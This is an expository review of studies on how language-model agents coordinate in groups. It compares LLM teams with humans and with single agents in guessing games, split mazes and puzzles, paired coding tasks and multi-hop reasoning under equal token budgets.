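In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared language models with human groups from an earlier experiment. Groups of 2 to 17 played ten games of up to 15 rounds. In half the games, the feedback also gave the size of the error. These are the success rates for people and for two of the models when they reasoned step by step:

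| Players | Feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | high or low | 86% | 100% | 95% |
| 4–7 | high or low | 48% | 100% | 76% |
| 10–17 | high or low | 35% | 45% | 15% |
| 2–3 | size of error | 98% | 98% | 48% |
| 4–7 | size of error | 64% | 80% | 4% |
| 10–17 | size of error | 50% | 30% | 5% |

The paper emphasizes that models generally did worse than people. But when the only feedback was "too high" or "too low", as in Riedl's experiment, DeepSeek-V3 did better than people at every group size. Each large-group figure comes from only 20 games.

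The groups differed more clearly in how they played. When people learned that their total was 10 too high, they lowered it by about 7.7 on average. The models lowered it by about 13.9, because each agent tried to correct too much of the error. People also often left their guess unchanged. In games where players were told the size of the error, 19% of people in groups of 10 or more kept the same number for the entire game, compared with 4% in groups of two or three. No language-model agent ever did. A player who never changes their number reduces how many players have to coordinate their changes, even though that player looks like a lazy agent.

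Maini and colleagues also told agents in small groups to develop a consistent, distinctive role and showed them the group's total. The groups then took longer to finish in five of six comparisons. This fits Riedl's finding that asking GPT-4.1 agents to complement each other did not significantly improve success.

Training had more effect. Maini and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, for giving a sensible reason to keep its previous guess. The untrained agents almost always changed their guess, and the most heavily trained almost never did. Groups with an intermediate amount of training often solved more games than either. Those agents may have learned when to let others make the correction, but randomly keeping their guesses more often would also help, so better performance doesn't establish whether they were adjusting to each other.

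### One agent or two

A group clearly doesn't beat an individual in this game, and Riedl did not try to show that it does. An agent that could choose the total by itself would find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses, but only 23% of the GPT-4.1 groups finished before round ten.

Teams that can send messages often do worse than one agent too. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had 32 models solve mazes alone and in pairs. Each pair was two copies of the same model, and each copy saw only half the map. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs. In one exchange, two agents failed because one gave coordinates as row and column and the other read them as column and row.

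A pair might do worse just because combining two half-maps is hard. Davidson and colleagues therefore also gave both halves to one agent, and about a third of the models did significantly worse than with a whole map. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used the same control with 11 models and 32 kinds of puzzle, scored from 0 to 1:

| Puzzles | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each |
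|---|---|---|---|
| Finding routes and other spatial tasks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Questions about relationships | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Scheduling and other tasks with constraints | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Combining the halves caused little loss by itself, so most of the loss came from having to do it with a partner. Agents invented facts, didn't ask for information they were missing, or accepted an answer without checking it. Telling agents to avoid these mistakes recovered about 38% of the loss.

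In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had either one coding agent or a pair of agents build two software features that might conflict. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of the 652 tasks, about half the rate of one agent building both features. Letting the agents exchange messages reduced conflicts between their code, so the messages seem to have changed what the agents did, but the pairs did not succeed more often.

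When teams outperform a single agent, they may simply have done more computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same total budget of "thinking tokens", the pieces of text a model produces while reasoning. On questions that require several steps, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for a team that debated and 37.6% for one that divided the question into steps. With 100 tokens, the debating team averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but the models had hardly any room to reason.

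Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. If a message depends only on what its sender knows, it can't contain more information about the answer than the sender has. A team can still do better if a single agent makes poor use of a long or confusing text. The theorem doesn't apply when each agent starts with facts that the other lacks, as in the split puzzles.

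A pair of agents that scores below a single agent may still be cooperating. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, neither half of the information is enough to work out the full answer, so two agents that reliably find it must be using each other's information. The average scores are weaker evidence because they include partial credit, which an agent could earn from its own half. The study does not compare the pairs with an agent that has only one half and no partner.

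Sun and colleagues also tested mixed pairs. Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents scored 0.87 together, two GPT-4.1-nano agents scored 0.35, and a pair with one of each scored 0.73. As with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, the change in score could come from the new partner's skill as well as from how well the two work together. An experimenter could keep the partner's skill the same by changing only one fact in a message, such as whether a square of the maze is a wall. If the experimenter also removed the randomness from the receiver's choices and the receiver then chose a different route, the altered message would be the only possible reason.
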